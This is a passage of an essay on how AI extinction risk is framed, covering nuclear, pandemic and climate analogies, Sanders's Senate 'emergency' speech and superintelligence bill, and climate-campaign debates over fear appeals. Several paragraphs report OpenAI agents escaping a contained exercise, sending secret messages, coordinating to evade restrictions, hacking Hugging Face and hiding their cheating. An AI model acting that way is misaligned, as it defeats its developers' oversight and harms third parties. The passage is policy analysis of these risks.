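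Agreement that humans may lose control of AI did not rise, even though this was a main theme of the packet. The change in questions probably explains this. Beforehand, participants considered mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, but afterwards they considered much stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement dropped in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers. This is consistent with the packet raising their concern, but Hou and colleagues did not test the difference between groups, and the result within the Doomsday group is inconclusive.

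The evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility participants assigned to users and developers, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The questions on responsibility concerned cases like a restaurant chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours, so the answers don't show whom readers would blame for a catastrophe. The evidence that the Doomsday readers described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards was inconclusive by Hou and colleagues' own standard, with a Bayes factor of 2.7, although they call it "strong evidence".

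Overall, an explicit warning changed people's general view of AI more than the choice of verbs did. The changes were under half a point, and the participants were Americans paid to read eight pages. The researchers measured the changes immediately and did not check whether they lasted even a week. The Doomsday packet also mixed several dangers and sources, so the experiment cannot show which part persuaded people.

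### Comparisons with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Experts who avoid robot imagery usually compare AI to another danger. In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The nuclear comparison is almost as old as the computer. According to an Oxford University Press article (2018) on early reactions to Alan Turing's work, newspapers found a pilot model of his ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". They also predicted mass redundancy and imagined humans dying out as "victims of their own brain products".

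Each comparison is an anchor with its own assumptions about speed, cause and remedy.

| Comparison | Speed | Cause | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Minutes to days | A government's decision, or a false alarm | Treaties, inspections, deterrence |
| Pandemic | Weeks to months | A pathogen that spreads by itself once it has a foothold | Early detection, containment, laboratory safety, vaccines |
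| Climate change | Decades to centuries | A by-product of useful activity | Emission limits, cleaner technology, adaptation |
| Nuclear winter | Months to years | A war that disrupts climate, farming and trade | Preventing the war, making food supplies more resilient |

Comparing AI to nuclear war conveys the scale of the danger and the need for governments to cooperate. It also gives a precedent, since rival states have signed treaties limiting their weapons and allowed each other to inspect them. But a bomb has no goals and no everyday use. Companies sell AI systems to millions of people who like using them, which makes a ban much harder to imagine. The comparison also suggests that the catastrophe will come as a single, unmistakable event.

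The Doomsday Clock has the same drawback. The *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), from the security board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before, and named AI among the dangers, together with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The clock is a very successful objectification, because it turns expert judgement into something anyone can read. But it puts dangers that develop at very different speeds on a single dial, and midnight represents a single moment, which suits a sudden event such as a missile strike better than a gradual one such as climate change.

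A pandemic fits other features of AI. A virus makes copies of itself, and so could an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. Small outbreaks can also give warning of large ones. Some people who worry about AI prefer to compare it more narrowly to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In both fields, researchers create the hazard in a laboratory and promise benefits, and outsiders have to trust their precautions. This comparison suggests regulating laboratories, whereas a natural pandemic has no maker to regulate. One weakness of comparing AI to a virus is that a capable AI system might plan around efforts to stop it, which a virus cannot do. Another is that many people now associate pandemics with bitter arguments over lockdowns and vaccines.

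People compare AI to climate change to describe a danger that grows out of ordinary economic activity while experts warn that worse is to come. ControlAI suggests telling people that climate change became a threat because humanity developed powerful technologies "without fully understanding their impact". The comparison fits a gradual AI catastrophe, but it could make a sudden one seem less urgent. *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025), an essay in the Wall Street Journal, argues that even abrupt changes such as melting ice sheets will take decades or centuries, which leaves time to adapt. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years do not think there will be time to adapt to it.

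Others who take the extinction risk seriously object that the climate comparison is partisan. In the United States the left cares about climate change far more than the right does, so conservatives who hear that AI is like climate change may oppose action on AI for that reason alone. The Associated Press poll gives this some support. Most Democrats and most Republicans said it was important to keep AI under human control, but Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was important to minimise environmental harm. Campaigners who tie AI to the environment might therefore lose some of the existing agreement, though this is only a plausible guess because the poll did not test the comparison. Many of the same people also find the comparison inaccurate, because they regard climate change as catastrophic but not existential, and they think that calling both dangers existential makes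 the word less clear.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a nuclear war if soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight. It would harm even countries that had not been bombed. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes how failed harvests, collapsing trade and a shortage of fertiliser could add to each other, and cites a model in which more people might die of famine than in the war itself.

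Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI does its damage in this indirect way. They point to disinformation that spreads distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake media that undermine a shared sense of reality. They object to equating AI with a nuclear attack because it encourages "all-or-nothing thinking", which they blame for some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. If they are right, governments should work on making societies more resilient now instead of waiting for a single decisive machine.

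Their comparison to nuclear winter describes how harm spreads from one system to another better than a comparison to nuclear war does, but it describes loss of control less well. Soot does not resist attempts to clear it, and the harms they list come from systems that people operate and could switch off. A nuclear winter also starts with a war, so the comparison still involves a sudden event. A comparison has to be familiar to be useful, and the *Wall Street Journal* essay complains that activists, politicians and journalists largely ignore nuclear winter. A speaker who uses it may have to explain nuclear winter as well as AI risk.

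ControlAI also recommends comparisons with less frightening things. Its guide mentions bridges and aircraft, which engineers must show to be safe before the public uses them, and nuclear reactors, whose safety features must be designed in from the start. These examples make regulation seem normal, and the group says it only wants AI to meet the standards of other high-risk engineering. But no one can calculate whether the most capable AI systems are safe in the way engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand, so the comparison could leave listeners thinking that the science already exists and only the law is missing.

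### The data centre as a physical object

Robots and bombs are images from films and history, but by 2026 many Americans also had a data centre nearby that they could connect with AI. Data centres are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, among other things. They use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. In November 2026, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the issue.

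Focus group participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance or let technology companies collect more of their personal information. Some were largely unpersuaded when told that data centres also support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Buchanan recalled them saying that those services already worked well enough and asking why more data centres should be built.

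This is a pollster's recollection at an online event, without a transcript or details of who took part. It shows that some people used these words, but not how common the feeling was.

The idea that the building stands for AI as a whole is an interpretation. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event, argued that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. He also warned against dismissing their complaints about electricity bills, water and the environment as irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the voters he had heard from were angry because the world seemed to be changing faster and slipping out of their control, not because of any one thing AI had done.

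On Persily's reading, the data centre would be an objectification of a diffuse unease, but a very different one from the robot. Data centres already exist, they have addresses and owners, and a town can refuse them planning permission. But people who picture AI risk this way may be thinking about their bills, privacy or jobs rather than about losing control of the technology.

The quotations could also have a simpler explanation, which is that people dislike the buildings themselves. "Nobody actually works" there is a reasonable complaint about a building that uses land and power but offers a town few permanent jobs. "Soulless" sounds more like a judgement on the technology, though people say it about office blocks too. To test this, researchers could ask residents about an automated warehouse with the same size, electricity demand and number of staff. If people disliked the warehouse just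 as much, AI would explain little of their reaction to data centres.

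## The case for calling AI an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". People who favour calling AI an emergency think that the danger justifies the word and that using it makes governments more likely to act.

### Sanders's speech to the Senate

Sanders named threats to jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy, but said he worried even more about what advanced AI could do to the future of the human race. He argued that the trouble had already started, pointing to major disruptions in air travel, banking and email, as Hindustan Times reports in *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He also cited Britain's prime minister, who had said that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months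 combined, and Australia's, who had said that an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) had hacked into the country's healthcare system. Sanders thought that such incidents could mark "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The cyberattacks are examples of misuse, and the Australian case looks like a small loss of control, but a bank outage is evidence about AI only if AI caused it.

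Sanders told senators he was not an expert and asked them to listen to people who were. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. He also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, as saying "We're playing with fire". Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

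Sanders then asked Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task. He expected people to call him an alarmist. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes his reply, in which he conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". By this argument, even an unlikely catastrophe can justify a pause if the chance is high enough and the loss bad enough.

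Two of his comparisons likened AI to everyday consumer products. If a toy injured children, he said, there would be an uproar, and if a restaurant made its customers sick, the health department would shut it down. These comparisons make the lack of rules for AI look absurd, but they also suggest an ordinary remedy, because a health department can close a restaurant without anyone declaring an emergency.

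The declaration has no legal effect. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, explains that under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare a national emergency. A president who does so can use special powers that other laws reserve for emergencies. A senator who says the same words has made a speech, and no vote followed this one. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency* presents it as an appeal to Donald Trump, but the passage it quotes demands action from Congress. (The "Mr. President" in the speech is how senators address whoever is chairing the session.)

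The speech only just meets the definition of emergency framing given earlier. Sanders called the threat grave, said that AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future", and demanded that Congress act at once. He asked for an exceptional measure but wanted Congress to pass it in the normal way, and unlike the speakers that securitization theory describes, he claimed no right to break the rules.

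### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had warned about job losses before he warned about extinction. In October 2025 a report from his office said that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. The first finding in his office's draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), concerned expert warnings of "catastrophic consequences" rather than electricity or water. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026), he told them to stop building machines that humans cannot control, and said that he and his colleagues would introduce legislation to pause development if the companies did not take appropriate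 action.

He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled that law on 23 September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

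The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording would have banned AI that merely matched human performance, arguably including some products already on sale. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

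That second test is hard to apply because nobody can safely check whether a system could overthrow a government. The bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meant as warning signs. They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Deception may be too broad a sign, since current systems have already shown it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination during an incident that summer. The scope of the ban would depend largely on how the new department interpreted "deception".

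Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Others who worry about AI were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not advanced by the time of the speech. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but Trump opposes this kind of restriction and could veto it.

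### The warnings that came before

Sanders was drawing on more than three years of public warnings, most of them more cautious than his. A letter from March 2023 was an early exception. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders recalls that more than 1,000 people, whom he describes as AI experts, asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, but the letter came close to a full emergency frame because it had a deadline and called for an exceptional measure.

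The one-sentence statement of May 2023, by contrast, said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no date and asked for no particular policy, so someone who expected the danger in 2070 could have signed it. This helps to explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it together with Hinton and Bengio.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. They argue that engineers train a modern AI system until it performs well rather than designing its goals, so it can end up with goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such goals, they say, would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would not survive. They want governments to agree on a worldwide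 halt and enforce it. They say they cannot predict when superintelligence will arrive, but this makes them more insistent, because they expect no clear signal that it is time to stop.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the letter of March 2023, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for building it. A worldwide ban on a technology is an exceptional measure, but the statement sets no deadline, and its conditions for lifting the ban make it read more like a licensing rule than an urgent warning.

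The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked only for the means to slow AI development down, which someone can support without wanting a slowdown now. Sanders does want one now. In September he compared the situation to a car speeding towards a cliff, whose driver needs to brake hard and not merely slow down. His prepared remarks for December nevertheless cited more than 1,000 scientists among those warning that humans could lose control of AI, and *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) links that figure to the letter. The scientists' support for the letter is evidence that they take the risk seriously, but it does not show that they would call AI an emergency or vote for his bill.

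### The argument in five premises

Sanders argues from precaution, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. A case for emergency language can start from either view and needs five premises.

1. The danger is grave.
2. There may be little time to prevent it.
3. Ordinary lawmaking is slower than AI progress.
4. People act on a danger when someone tells them about it plainly.
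5. Softening the message misleads them.

It is easy to confuse the claims that AI risk is real, that it is urgent, and that calling it an emergency helps. The first is about AI, while the second also depends on how long governments need to respond. The third is about how people react to the word "emergency", so no discovery about AI can settle it. A researcher can believe that AI may kill everyone within ten years and still expect the word to backfire. The word might also be very effective at frightening people about a danger that is small or far off.

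### How grave the danger is, and how soon it could come

The main support for the first premise is the judgement of people who know the technology well. Hinton, for example, estimates a 10 percent chance of losing about 8 billion people, which is an expected loss of 800 million lives. If the real chance were a tenth of that, the expected loss would still be 80 million. Sanders can therefore admit that he may be wrong without undermining his argument.

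The probability of extinction is also the weak point of the argument. Extinction is so bad that almost any probability of it gives an enormous expected harm, so the argument depends on whether the probability estimate is meaningful. Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Hinton's figure is an informed opinion. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. When people with similar expertise disagree this much, quoting one side cannot establish how likely extinction is.

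Some evidence comes from recent incidents rather than forecasts. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet in July 2026, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what OpenAI had meant to be a contained exercise. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. This shows that AI systems can already act together against their developer's wishes and go unnoticed for a while, but not that they could stop people from shutting them down once discovered. Extinction through loss of control would require something like that.

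The evidence on timing supports Sanders less than he suggested when he said that most scientists believe AI could become smarter than humans in the very near future. Of the experts he quoted, Hinton gave an estimate of a few decades, while Musk, the head of xAI, thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. A few decades would give several presidents and many Congresses time to pass laws in the usual way. In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread through society over decades, as those of electricity did, and objected to treating it as a separate, superintelligent species.

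Supporters of emergency framing have a good reply to the objection that the danger may be decades away. Urgency depends on how much time is left compared with how long prevention takes. If a treaty on superintelligence needs 15 years of negotiation, a danger 15 years away is urgent today. Since nobody knows the date, it makes sense to prepare for the earlier possibilities. Preparing too early wastes money and delays useful products, but preparing too late could allow irreversible harm. Casar argues from the pace of change, saying that in just four years the industry had gone from the first version of ChatGPT to models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". The change has indisputably been fast, though his claim about control is open to dispute because companies do control their models most of the time.

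This reply depends on how much harm a pause would do. Casar himself is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, and a pause could delay some of them. Trump's objection is about China. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and on that view an American pause would hand victory to a rival. Sanders answers that both countries have an interest in avoiding the most dangerous kinds of AI, and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev during the Cold War. The treaty is a reasonable precedent for cooperation between rivals but a weaker one for emergency politics, since the two sides reached it through years of ordinary diplomacy.

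### Whether lawmaking is too slow

By September 2026 Congress had still done little to restrain the AI industry, even though some of the industry's own leaders were asking for rules. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data centre bill in March, the stated aim was to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office). The superintelligence bill is based on the same reasoning. Setting up a department and writing technical rules could take years, and companies would normally keep training larger models in the meantime. The sponsors put the pause first so that the regulator doesn't begin its work several generations of AI behind.

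But Sanders usually explains Congress's failure to act differently. In his op-ed, he says the AI industry has spent more than $185 million to make sure that government does nothing. If he is right, many legislators' unwillingness to start is a bigger obstacle than the time lawmaking takes. Congress can move quickly when it wants to. It created the Department of Homeland Security, which involved a large reorganisation of the federal government, about 14 months after the attacks of September 2001.

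The two explanations have different implications for calling AI an emergency. If procedures are the problem, the right remedy would be a faster procedure, such as giving an existing agency temporary powers to halt a dangerous training run. Sanders has asked for a new law instead. If the problem is a lack of will, a declaration with no legal force might still help by putting pressure on legislators who would prefer to ignore the subject. The example of 2001 supports this only partly, because Americans had watched the attacks happen and no senator had to persuade them that there was an emergency.

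State action also weakens the claim that ordinary politics cannot keep up. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Supporters of the federal bill could fairly answer that no state can negotiate with China, and that independent oversight is much weaker than a ban.

### Plain speech and softened messages

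The remaining two premises concern the audience. Soares argued for them in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He claimed that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an expert mentions extinction with visible embarrassment, or hides it behind vaguer risks, listeners conclude it cannot be very serious. If the expert speaks as though concern were obviously sensible, listeners are more likely to take it seriously. He urged people who work on AI policy to say what they really believe. His evidence came mostly from conversations, including some with officials, so it shows that plain speech sometimes works, but not how often or with whom.

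Sanders has polling to support the idea that the public is ready to listen. Giella reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders cited figures showing that 70 percent oppose AI data centres in their area and 81 percent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. He also said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit data centres, a slightly different count from the 40 of 41 contests mentioned earlier. These figures don't show that plain warnings cause people to act, since many of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Hou and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing this. Its Doomsday packet made readers somewhat more negative about AI, but the experiment measured opinions, not actions. Critics with experience of climate campaigns doubt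 that such warnings prompt action at all, and argue that frightening language can leave people feeling helpless.

The claim that softening misleads is partly a moral one. On this view, the public is entitled to researchers' real estimates, even if plain speech persuades nobody. If a researcher privately thinks there is a one in five chance of extinction but publicly mentions only "challenges" and "responsible innovation", listeners will underestimate how much danger the researcher sees. They cannot correct the error themselves, and they may support weaker policies than they would with full information.

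People who would rather lead with jobs or children can answer that emphasizing one risk is not lying about the others. A politician who warns a parents' meeting about chatbots has not denied that AI could cause extinction. Sanders did something similar in his Senate speech, which covered jobs, privacy and children as well as survival. The charge of misleading people is much stronger against someone who plays down the extinction risk when asked directly.

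The duty to be plain also requires a speaker to convey the uncertainty along with the danger. Hinton sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe over a few decades, some of his colleagues think it far higher, and others think it negligible. That is alarming enough without the word "emergency", and a listener who heard only the word might reasonably assume that the experts agree and that the catastrophe is a year or two away. Sanders avoided part of this problem by admitting that his critics might be right, but most headlines about his speech included the words "national emergency" and left out the admission.

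## The case against emergency framing, from the climate and nuclear movements

Some climate campaigners criticized the word "emergency." In *Climate crisis?* (2009), Patrick Hodder and Brian Martin of the University of Wollongong in Australia set out a detailed case against it. They thought climate change was vitally important and wanted action soon, but they doubted that emergency framing would bring it. They looked to the earlier movement against nuclear war for evidence.

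They were more concerned about three beliefs that usually come with the word than about the word itself. People who speak of a climate emergency tend to assume that no social issue is more urgent, that the solution is policy change at the top, and that treating the problem as an emergency is an effective way to get that change.

### Hodder and Martin's objections

Calling climate change an emergency implies that it should come before other causes. Hodder and Martin list several with millions of lives at stake, including HIV, global poverty and smoking, which alone could kill a billion people this century by one estimate. People who have spent years on one of those causes are unlikely to drop it, so ranking the causes turns groups that could have helped each other into rivals. The emergency framing can also divide the climate movement itself, because those who want the most drastic targets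 can accuse everyone else of selling out and say there is no time for internal debate.

Their second objection is to relying on governments. If time is short, only governments seem able to act fast enough, and campaigners often cite the American mobilisation in the Second World War, the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo programme. Hodder and Martin reply that governments did these things because a war threatened their survival or a rival threatened their prestige. Climate change does not threaten the governments of rich countries as immediately, and many of them depend on fossil fuels and economic growth. Policies imposed on a reluctant public may also provoke a backlash that undoes them. Hodder and Martin would rather build a mass movement that governments feel obliged to follow.

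Emergency talk may also discourage the people who would have to join that movement. If the problem seems overwhelming, they may decide that nothing they do will matter and stop paying attention. Many people already considered climate change important, so Hodder and Martin saw little use in telling them it was even worse than they thought, and wanted campaigners to offer practical ways to take part.

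A shortage of time also makes social and political change look too slow, which favours large technical fixes. One example is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Critics of emergency framing object that geoengineering assumes people can control a system they do not fully understand, and that it leaves the causes of climate change in place.

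Exaggeration also gives sceptics an easy reason to dismiss the whole subject. At the time, 41 percent of Americans said that news about global warming was exaggerated. In 2006 Mike Hulme, a former director of Britain's Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research, had similarly accused activists, politicians, the media and even some scientists of "confusing the language of fear, terror and disaster" with what they could observe. He also warned that talk of catastrophe could tip society onto a "negative, depressive and reactionary trajectory". James Risbey, an Australian climate scientist, answered that the science was alarming and that it was not alarmist to say so.

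Finally, Hodder and Martin think an emergency movement is vulnerable whether disaster comes late or early. If warming is slower than campaigners predicted, the public may dismiss them as alarmists. For example, some Arctic specialists at the time expected summer sea ice to disappear before 2013, and it did not. If warming is fast and the movement fails to transform the economy in time, its members may feel they have lost and give up, even though they could still prevent a great deal of harm.

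### "Six months to save the world"

Helen Caldicott, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, warned audiences in mid-1980 that they had "six months to save the world". She believed that nuclear war was likely if Ronald Reagan won the presidential election that November. Reagan won and served two terms, and no nuclear war followed. Hodder and Martin acknowledge that Caldicott's scare tactics brought many people into the movement over the years, but say that her exaggerations put others off.

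The movement kept growing after the missed deadline. In 1982 millions marched against nuclear weapons, mostly in Western Europe and the United States. Many of them believed that a nuclear war would destroy civilisation or end human life. Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, argued that the extinction claim had little or no scientific basis. He suggested that some people exaggerated to stir others into action, but that exaggeration could also justify doing nothing. In 2009 he and Hodder still maintained that most people in Africa, South America and South Asia would have come through a nuclear war unscathed. That looks too confident given the famine model mentioned earlier, although even a famine on that scale would not necessarily cause extinction.

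The movement faded when the Cold War ended in 1989, and within a few years most peace organisations had shrunk to a handful of committed people. The American and Russian arsenals were smaller by then, but they could still kill tens of millions. Tension between India and Pakistan, both by then nuclear powers, rose sharply in 2001 and 2002, but nuclear war was no longer a leading political issue in the countries where crowds had marched against it.

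Hodder and Martin conclude that the sense of crisis produced a large movement that did not last, and that the governments that owned the weapons never came to share that sense of crisis. They add that all-or-nothing thinking left activists with no plan for a limited nuclear war, such as a few bombs in South Asia, which could kill millions without threatening humanity. They compare this to a fire brigade that puts all its effort into warning people about fires and never prepares to fight one.

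Their history is less conclusive than they suggest. The most obvious reason the antinuclear movement faded is that the danger seemed smaller after the Cold War, and they acknowledge that the risk had fallen from its peak. They also describe an earlier movement, in the late 1950s, that focused on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, a harm that was already happening. It helped win a partial test ban in 1963 and then faded too. Movements seem to lose momentum after a success or a change in circumstances, whether or not anyone has warned them that only six months remain.

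The marches are also hard to reconcile with the claim that emergency talk disempowers people, since millions of frightened people protested. Governments did not entirely ignore the issue, either. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, including the American ones whose arrival in Europe had led many of the marchers to protest. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty, but Hodder and Martin do not discuss it.

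### The reply from climate emergency campaigners

*Don't Mention the Emergency?* (2018), a handbook from the local Melbourne campaign group Darebin Climate Action Now, responds to Hulme and others who think fear does not work. Its main advice is to describe the threat vividly, and then a response large enough to deal with it. Campaigns against smoking and drink-driving follow the same pattern.

The handbook also argues from honesty, much as Soares does about AI. It quotes the journalist David Wallace-Wells, whose widely read 2017 magazine article described the worst that global warming could do. He thought the public should know about even a one percent chance of setting off a chain reaction that could end the human race. In another argument, the handbook claims that people tend to assume the truth lies between two opposing views, so a mild message will leave them with too mild a belief.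 That may be so, but it gives every campaigner a reason to overstate, which fits less well with the argument from honesty.

The handbook's view of governments is almost the opposite of Hodder and Martin's. It advises campaigners to evoke anger and courage instead of guilt, and describes appeals to change personal habits as a distraction that industry has encouraged. It cites a study in which people who doubted that climate change was a serious threat did not respond to calls for individual action but were more supportive of government action. It also disputes the idea that emergencies make people passive or selfish, citing the 55,000 people who helped clean up after floods in Brisbane.

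It is most useful for its close look at two studies that critics of fear often cite. One, whose title began "Fear won't do it", relied on 30 interviews, focus groups with 27 people and an online survey of 63. Despite the title, it found that frightening images hold people's attention and recommended pairing them with advice on what to do. The other, from 2011, reported that dire messages made people more sceptical about global warming. Its participants were 97 undergraduates, and the dire message they received was that nothing could be done. The study therefore tested the effect of hopelessness, and few people who declare an emergency say that the situation is hopeless.

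The handbook credits The Climate Mobilization, an American group, with persuading Bernie Sanders to strengthen his calls for climate action during his 2016 campaign. It also tells readers to apply the brakes and not just take a foot off the accelerator, an image Sanders used about superintelligence eight years later.

### Experiments that change only the word

In 2019 *The Guardian* announced that it would prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", which its editor thought sounded too gentle. Researchers have since tested in several experiments whether such terms make a difference.

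*Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) showed people mock tweets of news stories that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". Each tweet appeared to come from the Associated Press and had a headline, an image and the opening of a story, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?* (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2024) randomly gave each participant one of five terms and asked how familiar, concerning and urgent it was. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared ten terms in 63 countries and then repeated the test in the United States.

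| Experiment | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Hart | 2,333 | The term did not affect fear, hope, policy support or intended political action. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy. |
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues | 5,137 US residents | "Climate change" and "global warming" caused the most concern. Support for policies was about the same for every term. |
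| Goldwert and colleagues | 6,132 across both experiments | The term did not affect willingness to act. In the US test it did not affect concern or policy support either. |

"We were pretty surprised that the terminology has such minimal effects," Feldman told Grist. Bruine de Bruin thinks the older terms did better in her experiment because they were more familiar, and people find it hard to worry about something they are not sure they have heard of. *Just say “climate change”*, a press release from her university's USC Price School, calls the gentler approach "more effective". That overstates the result, because the gentler terms did not win more support for climate policies. Party mattered far more than wording, with 91 percent of Democrats concerned about "climate change" compared with 37 percent of Republicans.

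Calling the problem an emergency therefore had no measurable benefit for campaigners in these tests, and in one it slightly reduced their credibility. This agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding that changing the verbs in articles about AI made little difference. But Hodder and Martin had said that the word was not the important part. A reader who sees "emergency" in one tweet has not heard anyone argue that climate change must come first and that governments must take exceptional measures. These experiments did not test the effect of that whole argument, or of hearing it for years. Axios notes that long exposure might build support for action or make some people lose interest.

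Some researchers who look at policy instead of survey answers are more positive about emergency framing. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene*, a short 2021 review of threat language, calls "climate emergency" the most effective of the frames it considers and links it to innovative policy. But the causation may run the other way, because a city council that declares a climate emergency probably already wanted to act on climate change.

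### When fear moves people to act

Feldman and Hart also varied the topic of the stories, which had more effect than the wording. News about the effects of climate change made people more afraid and less confident that action could make a difference (New Statesman, 2021).

Efficacy is central to the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* discusses the model and its predecessors. In the model, people who hear a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

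People who answer yes to both questions try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. People who answer no are still afraid, so they try to control the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the problem or decide that the messenger is manipulating them. A picture of a diseased lung might lead one smoker to call the helpline printed beside it, while another, who has already failed to quit five times, might cover the picture up. According to the model, a more frightening picture would make the first smoker more likely to call and the second more likely to cover it up.

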